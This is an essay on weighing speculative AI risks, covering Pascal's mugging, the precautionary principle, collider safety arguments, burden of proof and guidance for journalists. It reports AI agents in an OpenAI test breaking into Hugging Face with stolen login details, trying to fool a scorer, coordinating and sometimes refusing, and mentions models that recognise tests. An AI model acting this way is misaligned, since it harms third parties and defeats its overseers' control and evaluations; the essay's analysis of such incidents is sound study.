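Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He pointed out that a short description can specify an enormous number. In one notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and adding a single arrow gives a power tower of 7.6 trillion threes. A story becomes less believable as it gets more complex, but the numbers in it can grow much faster than its probability falls.

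Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has no weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the promised reward until, by Pascal's own reckoning, even the tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet a good investment. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the trick more realistic. Its mugger wants a free pint of beer and relies on the minuscule chance that an everyday act will alter the long-term future of humanity.

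Philosophers and bloggers have proposed several ways to avoid Pascal's mugging. One is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. This rule is simple, but it would ignore a thousand separate risks just below the cut-off, which together add up to nearly 0.1%. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes that the probability of an event multiplied by its value should never exceed a fixed limit. That stops the mugger, but nobody has a principled way to choose the limit.

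The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", under which a claim that one person can decide the fate of many others becomes less probable the more people are at stake. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss such a claim even when they had good evidence for it.

None of these limits excludes a risk of several per cent. It is far above any sensible cut-off, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. With L at 200, a 5% risk gives an expected loss of ten years' output, which is huge but far smaller than what the mugger offers. The leverage penalty hardly applies, because a country like the United States has about 1 in 24 of the world's people and is not claiming an extraordinary position when it says its laws could affect everyone else.

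But the relevant probability is the chance that a measure prevents the disaster, which is p multiplied by r. If the risk is 5% and a law cuts it by a tenth, the law has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the disaster. If a donation to a campaign group cuts the same risk by one part in a trillion, that chance is 1 in 20 trillion, and only an astronomical L can make the donation look worthwhile. Someone who cites a 5% risk to justify the donation is therefore still using the mugger's argument.

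A mugger can also claim a probability of 5%. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the people giving high probabilities of AI catastrophe include leading scientists in the field. That is a reason to listen to them, but Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the scientists' numbers are only judgments. The better answer is that forecasters outside the AI companies, including many who doubt the danger, also give figures far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

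### Precaution in both directions

Many governments already have a rule for acting under uncertainty, the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This only rules out one excuse for doing nothing, and hardly anyone disagrees with it. A strong version says that nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement came close to this by saying that an activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

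The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including following the principle itself. Releasing a new drug and withholding it might both harm people, so the principle forbids both. It seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Applied to AI, it would forbid building a superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and also a permanent ban, which might deny hundreds of millions of people a cure.

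Sunstein's objection defeats the strong version of the precautionary principle as a general rule, but he defended a narrower version for cases where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign probabilities to it. Even in those cases, he thought governments should consider the cost of the precautions and the risks they create. Many people would put superintelligence in that category.

The weak version has the opposite fault, because it allows a government to act before there is proof but gives no guidance on how strongly. The action threshold provides that guidance but requires an estimate of the probability. When the estimate is very uncertain, a government can at least check whether its decision would change anywhere in the plausible range. For the $120 billion measure, the decision is the same at every probability from 0.12% to 10%.

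### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Scientists did try to prove that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the world. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The collider was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of the whole experiment about a hundred thousand times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

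This argument had a gap. A cosmic ray hits the Earth at enormous speed, so any tiny black hole it made would probably fly out, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and his colleagues replied that physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once. Even if they didn't, very dense stars would have trapped the fast ones, and those stars still exist. The review concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

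Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, accepted that the arguments were thorough but asked how likely they were to contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument (A) is correct. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

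Mistakes of this kind do happen. An earlier American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After they corrected the argument, the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion a year. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) complains that the 2008 review was written by five physicists who all worked at CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. The review lists one of the five at an institute in Moscow, but CERN did commission it.

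The weak point in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless does not make it likely that they are deadly. If P(X | not A) is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability of catastrophe in their example falls from one in a million to two in a billion. Suppose cancelling the collider would have wasted $6 billion, or about 0.0001 of world output in 2008. With L at 200 and the risk removed completely, cancelling was worthwhile only if the overall probability was above about 1 in 2 million. Cancelling would therefore have been justified at one in a million but not at two in a billion, and no experiment could have shown which estimate was right.

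Critics suspected that reasoning like this would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A superintelligence differs from a pencil because people can describe how it might be dangerous, even if parts of the description are weak.

For AI, the formula matters most when somebody claims to be nearly certain. Suppose a company argues that the risk from a new model is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 2% risk if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000. The formula also applies to confident pessimists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound, and puts the risk of extinction at 99% if it is and 5% if it isn't. That reader's overall estimate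 should be about 71%, well below the certainty in the book's title.

Ord and colleagues also explain that adding independent arguments makes a reassurance more reliable. If the company had a second argument, also with a 5% chance of being flawed, both would fail only 0.25% of the time, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 20,000. This works only if the errors are independent, which they won't be if two teams rely on the same test and the model can recognise it.

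### Rules that wait for a trigger

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. For example, if a model doubles the rate at which novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, a law might require its developer to restrict access until outsiders have tested the safeguards. Sceptics who are sure no model will ever do this lose very little by agreeing to such a law, and people who are worried get a commitment before any emergency.

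AI companies already have rules of this kind, and these led several of them to add safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among the models that received them. Google DeepMind has an early-warning threshold below its danger threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to cross it for chemical and biological risks. In Douglas's terms, all three companies preferred false alarms to missed dangers.

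California's government has moved in this direction after first demanding harder evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed the state's bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, he said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", as Casper and colleagues note. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told him that evidence should include simulations, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries, as well as observed harm. They argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage.

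The report doesn't support or oppose any particular bill. Its recommendations, which include disclosure of safety practices and test results, overlap with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. These duties don't need a trigger because they are cheap. If disclosure cost $1 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by only a thousandth, it would be worth the cost if that risk were at least about 0.08%, even without counting the value of the evidence it produced.

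Some sceptics think even this goes too far. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risk of AI compared with other computer systems. Triggers can also restrict models that add little danger, as a rule based on answering questions about viruses would have done. AI made novices far better at answering such questions without clearly helping them in the laboratory. Officials may also be reluctant to relax a rule once it exists. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds based on computing power or the number of users are imperfect, and want regulators to be able to replace them.

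People who fear catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that a trigger may go off too late or not at all. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had finished measuring what they could do. Casper and colleagues add that evidence accumulates fastest about things that are easy to measure. For example, explicit prejudice in a chatbot's answers is easy to find, but subtler associations survive the training that removes it. A system of triggers will have the same bias toward what is easy to measure. Casper and colleagues also criticize an earlier proposal by Bommasani and others for a "blueprint" matching policies to conditions. They find it too vague to use, because nobody could tell when one was complete.

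The worst problem is who decides whether a trigger has been met. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that AI companies now choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. Bommasani pointed out in 2025 that AI had no established way to form a scientific consensus that could settle such questions. The IPCC's authors argue until they agree and, where they can't, report the disagreement using standard terms for likelihood, which gives a government much more information than a 4–3 vote among pathologists.

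### Who should have to prove what

Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss catastrophic risk. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is worse. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be worse than either mistake. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

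This is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but it supports less action than it seems to. With L at 200, cutting a 1 in 10 million risk by a tenth is worth about $240 million, which would justify a lot of research but not a 90-day wait. Some of the burden of proof therefore returns to the people giving the warning, who have to show that the risk is higher if they want more than research.

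Others want developers to prove that their systems are safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The American nuclear regulator already requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. A reactor that barely met this limit would have about a 1% chance of a meltdown in a century, so a comparable rule for extinction would have to be much stricter. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

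It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers because they have the data, decide when to train and release a model, and make the profits. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that experts still disagree about whether safety cases suit such systems. A law that demanded complete proof would therefore amount to a ban, and its supporters should have to justify it as one by showing that catastrophe is probable enough to outweigh everything that would be lost under a ban.

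A fairer approach makes the burden of proof depend on the measure. A company that wants to train or release a model beyond an agreed danger line should have to show that the risk is below a limit the government has set. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess a risk objectively and another argue that the danger is real. The second team should not work for the company. People who want a worldwide halt should have to show that the danger is great enough to justify the halt and that the halt would reduce it.

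Often neither side will be able to prove its case, so the default matters more than the standard of proof. For an ordinary chatbot, the default should be release. For a model beyond the danger line, the default could be a 90-day wait, which evaluators could extend only by naming a specific test they still needed to run.

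## How a writer should weigh speculative risks against observed harms and benefits

A regulator can ask for another test before allowing a release, but journalists covering a warning like Coxon's usually have to publish within hours. Few people liked the coverage in September 2026. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that it left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Bode (2026) was angrier in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writing that the press had falsely told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Neither claim came from Coxon or Hubinger, who were warning about AI that nobody has built yet. A system could also be dangerous without being aware.

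Writers can avoid most of these failures by taking seven steps, which apply to reassurances as much as to warnings.

### 1. State the exact claim

Readers can't judge a claim until they know which harm it predicts, by when, and who or what would cause it. "AI threatens humanity" might mean that a criminal will use a chatbot to make a virus by 2028, or that a superintelligence will kill everyone by 2100. A trial of how well novices do laboratory work is good evidence about the virus risk but not about the superintelligence risk.

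A writer describing the cause of an incident should include the people involved. "Rogue AI attacks company" leaves out OpenAI, which had weakened the safeguards for its test and let the test continue after a security alert. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test" is hardly longer, and readers can see from it whom to question.

### 2. Name the kind of evidence

"Evidence" can mean anything from a death certificate to a thought experiment, and readers often assume a stronger kind than the writer has. The table lists the kinds roughly from most to least direct.

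| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | Deepfake pornography of real people | How many people it affects |
| Field incident | The break-in at Hugging Face | How often agents would do this under normal safeguards |
| Controlled test | The laboratory trial with 153 novices | How much newer models would help |
| Trend | The growing length of the coding tasks AI can finish | When the growth will stop |
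| Expert judgment | Hubinger's "more than 10%" | Whether skill in AI research helps anyone forecast extinction |
| Argument | Power helps with almost any goal, so AI will seek it | Whether real systems behave that way |

This step is harder when the description of an event already contains an interpretation. On 29 August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of the Hugging Face break-in, which he also recorded as a video, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that three secret AI "civilizations" had risen and fallen at OpenAI within three months. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that he called two of the agents Philip and Alexander (Wright, 2026).

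The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) reprinted his objections in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth denied that agents could feel time passing, become "giddy with excitement" or die. He thought such language distracted people from OpenAI's poor containment, misled them about why the agents had acted and encouraged calls for AI rights.

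Patel replied that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words like "intention" and "motivation". Goedecke (2026) gives the best argument for Patel's side in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. Someone who thinks of agents as roughly human-like will expect them to form hierarchies, help one another and sometimes refuse, as they did. This need not imply that agents have feelings, just as people say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that a company has a mind.

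Seth is right about feelings, since OpenAI's records can show that an agent wrote in capital letters but not that it was excited. But his own description is also misleading. He says agents do what their code tells them to do, just as water runs down a slope. A reader who took this literally would expect agents to do only what programmers had planned, but nobody at OpenAI wrote code telling them to attack Hugging Face. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who warns that people who think of these systems as mere tools will imagine them as more passive and less clever than they are.

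A writer can use human verbs to describe behaviour that appears in the records, but not to make claims about what the agents experienced. "The agents looked for a way to fool the scorer" is fine, but "the agents were desperate to fool the scorer" is not. "Civilization" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests cities and centuries of history when the records contain about 1,200 agents and a message board. Wright admits that he used "groupthink" and "altruism" in his own coverage. "Altruism" is harder to defend because it attributes a motive to the agents, while "groupthink" describes a pattern in their messages.

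### 3. Hold forecast benefits to the same standard as forecast disasters

A writer should hold predicted harms and predicted benefits to the same standard of evidence, because demanding proof only of the harms prejudges the question. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He has also warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Both are forecasts by the head of a company that sells AI. A writer who dismisses the warning as salesmanship should therefore be at least as suspicious of the predicted cures. If the writer instead reports the warning as fact, they should explain why the cures don't deserve the same treatment.

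A writer can fairly give Waymo's crash record more weight than the promise of a cancer drug, because the record describes what has already happened.

Forecasts of ordinary harms need the same treatment. El Louadi divides AI's risks into "observable" and "speculative" ones, and he lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" under the current impact of observable risks. That figure is also a forecast, because it counts jobs that people might lose later. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measured among young workers would have been a better example of a current impact.

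### 4. Give size and likelihood separately, with baselines

"A serious risk" can mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe, and readers need to know which. They also need to know the baseline level of risk or success without AI. If a chatbot makes novices three times as likely to finish a dangerous laboratory task, their success rate might have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. People give very different answers when they think in percentages than when they think in odds, so it helps to give both, such as "5%, or 1 in 20".

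Writers often leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

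Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. They then asked 2,309 people in Britain about daily deaths in either the past week or the coming week. The table shows average trust in the number on a seven-point scale.

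| Experiment | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

Adding a range made little difference to people's trust in the number. Trust fell by a statistically significant amount only in the 12-country study, which was large enough to detect very small effects, and even there people trusted the source of the number no less. The vague caveat lowered trust more every time. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was between 3.7% and 4.1% thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it about as much.

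So "between 1% and 10%" is usually better than "nobody can be sure". But these experiments used official statistics and forecasts for the following week, and no one has collected data on past AI catastrophes. A range of expert guesses can look more scientific than it is, so a writer who gives a range for extinction should add that it comes from people's judgments. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test how readers respond to doubts about the quality of the evidence behind a number, but some readers may trust the number less, which is reasonable.

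### 5. State interests on every side

Readers can't allow for a motive they don't know about, and naming only one side's motives makes the other side look neutral. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes the prospect of superintelligence as remote. In a note at the end, Brookings discloses that Meta gives it unrestricted funding and denies that donations influenced the findings. Meta would benefit if policymakers agreed with the article. The disclosure doesn't refute anything in the article, but a journalist who quotes it beside a warning from Anthropic should mention Meta's funding as well as Anthropic's financial interest.

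Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, had written about the strange talk of the people behind the "existential risk" panic. A friend told him that strange talk didn't make the risks unreal, and Marshall agreed. In October, he wrote in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that if these people weren't reliable, he wasn't clear who was.

The friend had sent Marshall a report by RAND, a think tank with close ties to the US government and military. Marshall found its recommendations sensible, especially that public institutions should decide whether new systems are safe before companies release them, but he didn't understand some of its assumptions about existential risk. RAND has interests too. In 2023 it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.

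A writer will probably never find a perfectly reliable source, so it is better to ask which claims depend on having one. Hugging Face can confirm from its own records that someone broke in, whatever anyone thinks of OpenAI, but no source, however honest, can confirm what a superintelligence would do.

A person's employer is also a poor guide to their opinion. Hurley describes a theory that people at Google see AI as ordinary technology while people at Anthropic see it as human-like. But Shevlin works at Google DeepMind, and so does Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wants researchers to stop using loaded terms like "suicide" for agents. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, but that doesn't fit the OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring.

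### 6. Match prominence to evidence and stakes

Readers judge what experts think partly by how much space each side gets. Giving a fringe view equal space therefore misleads them, an error known as *false balance*, and so does leaving out a view with substantial support, which makes experts seem to agree more than they do.

The best-known case is climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) argued that leading American newspapers had misled readers by balancing scientists against people who denied that humans were warming the planet. They examined 636 articles published in four newspapers between 1988 and 2002. According to SpaceDaily, 52.7% of them gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that climate change was entirely natural.

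False balance can mislead even readers who know how experts are divided. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed all participants how a panel of economists had voted on a question, and some participants also read one comment from each side. On one question, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the votes. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the economists.

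Explanations reduce the effect of false balance, though perhaps not completely. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views made people think scientists agreed less about climate change, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. Northwestern University (2022) reported that emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight people gave to deniers. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports an experiment in which warning readers about false balance beforehand neutralised its effect.

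These findings apply to AI only where the evidence clearly favours one side. Models have broken into real computers, so an article about whether they can do this shouldn't give half its space to someone who says they can't. Experts are divided about extinction, so quoting both sides is fair. But a debate between Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of doom, and Andreessen, who compares the worry to religion, leaves out the many researchers whose estimates lie in between.

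Quoting only moderate people can mislead readers as well. Koehler ran a similar experiment with film reviews, in which everyone saw a summary of the critics' scores. Those who saw only the summary rated the critics' agreement at 3.63 on average. Those who also read opposing extreme reviews rated it at 2.53, and those who also read two typical reviews rated it at 4.48. A writer on AI should therefore choose quotations carefully and also describe the spread of opinion.

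*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* recommends weighting each position by the evidence that supports it. This requires looking at what experts base their views on, as well as how many hold them. The climate consensus rests on measurements and tested physics, while a median P(doom) only summarises opinions, so a headline like "experts agree on 5%" would exaggerate how much anyone knows.

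Writers should also separate evidence from policy. Inkstain (2008) criticised the Boykoffs' study for mixing the findings of climate science with the question of what governments should do about them, which people can reasonably dispute even if they accept the science. Someone can likewise accept every fact about the Hugging Face break-in and still oppose a pause, and an article that quotes them as doubting the danger misrepresents them.

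How much coverage a risk deserves depends on how severe the harm would be as well as how strong the evidence is. A weakly supported warning that millions could die may deserve a long article, because readers and officials need to examine it while the deaths could still be prevented, but the headline shouldn't treat the warning as established.

### 7. Say what would change the assessment, and correct early accounts

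Assessments of AI go out of date quickly, so readers need to know the date of the evidence and what would overturn the assessment. In July 2025, a Brookings article said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment. Thirteen months later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. The article would have stayed useful for longer if it had said what evidence would show that time was running out, such as AI leading a tenth of a laboratory's research.

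Research on the media goes out of date too. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, found that researchers had cited the Boykoffs' 2004 study more than 800 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. So their team, which included one of the Boykoffs, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% described those causes accurately and about 6% were falsely balanced. The two studies used different sets of newspapers, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the 2004 figure of 52.7% clearly doesn't describe recent coverage well.

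Early accounts of incidents need correcting even sooner. The outside investigators found a different motive for the break-in than the one OpenAI gave in July. A newspaper that printed the July explanation should update the original article, because people will keep finding it through search engines.

Three months after the break-in became public, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) reviewed how people had reacted. Congressman Ted Lieu had written that the agents chose a leader and included "kamikaze agents". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had seen signs of "a whole emergent AI society". Higgins attributes these reactions to a willingness to repeat AI companies' stories about how powerful their products are. He also usefully points out that METR's report did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the security breach. Journalists should have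 told readers about those gaps.

But Higgins overcorrects. He says the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. He also objects to the word "hacking", but the agents used other people's login details to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, which most people would call hacking. He also counts a question from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as an overreaction, but calling it panic doesn't answer it. Hobbhahn reasonably asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

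Someone correcting an exaggerated story should check the correction as carefully as the original. Both Lieu's post and Higgins's review would have been more accurate if they had kept to what the agents did, what OpenAI had told them to do and what nobody had yet investigated.

### Three sentences rewritten

| Faulty | Corrected |
|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone by 2030. | Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic for four months, says people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. No known incident has come close to this. In a 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, assuming it advances rapidly. |
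| There is no evidence that AI is dangerous. | AI models have broken into the computers of real organisations, though nobody has reported a death as a result. In the largest laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 did not clearly help novices make a virus. No experiment has tested whether AI could cause human extinction. |
| Regulation will delay cures. | If AI companies had to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, any cures that depend on the next model might arrive about 90 days later. Nobody knows how many lives those cures would save, or how much safer the wait would make AI. |

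The main problem with "AI could kill everyone by 2030" is the word "could", which makes the sentence true whether the chance is one in a billion or one in two. The corrected version attributes the claim and gives a 5% estimate from people outside the companies. That estimate covers a later date and a lesser disaster than Coxon's claim, so the writer must state both differences instead of putting 5% next to "kill everyone". A longer article should add that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still holds equity in OpenAI.

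The claim that "there is no evidence that AI is dangerous" combines several dangers and is false for at least one of them. The correction gives the strongest evidence on each side and the date of the models in the trial, because a similar trial with the models of late 2026 might have a different result. If that trial found that AI doubled novices' success, the writer would have to revise the correction's second sentence but not its third.

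"Regulation will delay cures" states a forecast as fact and doesn't say which regulation. Making companies report serious incidents would hardly delay cures, while a five-year halt might delay them a great deal. A better sentence names one rule and gives the expected delay, so readers can compare it with other proposals.

The corrected versions are much too long for headlines, but a headline can still follow the method. "Former Anthropic researcher says AI's builders fear extinction" gives the source and doesn't present the fear as a finding.

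### When the most important harm is hard to measure

The strongest objection to this method is that ranking claims by their evidence favours whatever is easy to measure, whether or not it is important. Companies keep records of crashes and break-ins, so those will always look better supported than the slow loss of human control. Present harms that nobody counts, such as those from biased hiring software, can also look speculative beside a robotaxi crash. A harm that would leave no survivors can never reach the top of the ranking, because nobody would be left to record it.

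El Louadi's ranking has the entry "None observed" for the misalignment of a superintelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the entry would be the same whether such a system would be harmless or deadly. It therefore can't justify moving the danger to the bottom of a list of priorities.

A writer should use the ranking only to decide how confidently to state a claim. How much the claim matters also depends on the size of the harm, which is why the method keeps size and likelihood apart. Suppose one AI product certainly kills 1,000 people a year, and another has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 100 million. On average the second would kill 100,000 people a year, a hundred times as many. But if the 0.1% is a guess and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 1%, the average could be anywhere from 100 deaths a year to a million. The writer should tell readers about both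 products and explain that the first death toll is known, while the second product's average toll could be far higher or much lower.

It also helps to distinguish between a search that found nothing and no search at all. Before July 2026, a journalist could truthfully have written that nobody had reported Anthropic's models breaking into real organisations during tests. When Anthropic searched its records, it found three cases. "Anthropic has not checked" would have been more useful than "there is no evidence", and it might have prompted someone to check.

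Some bias toward documented harms will remain, because an editor can illustrate a break-in with documents and a named victim but has only arguments and disagreeing experts to illustrate a possible loss of control. Editors can reduce this bias by assigning reporters to investigate things nobody is measuring, such as how many people biased hiring software turns away or how often AI agents exceed their instructions in ordinary offices.
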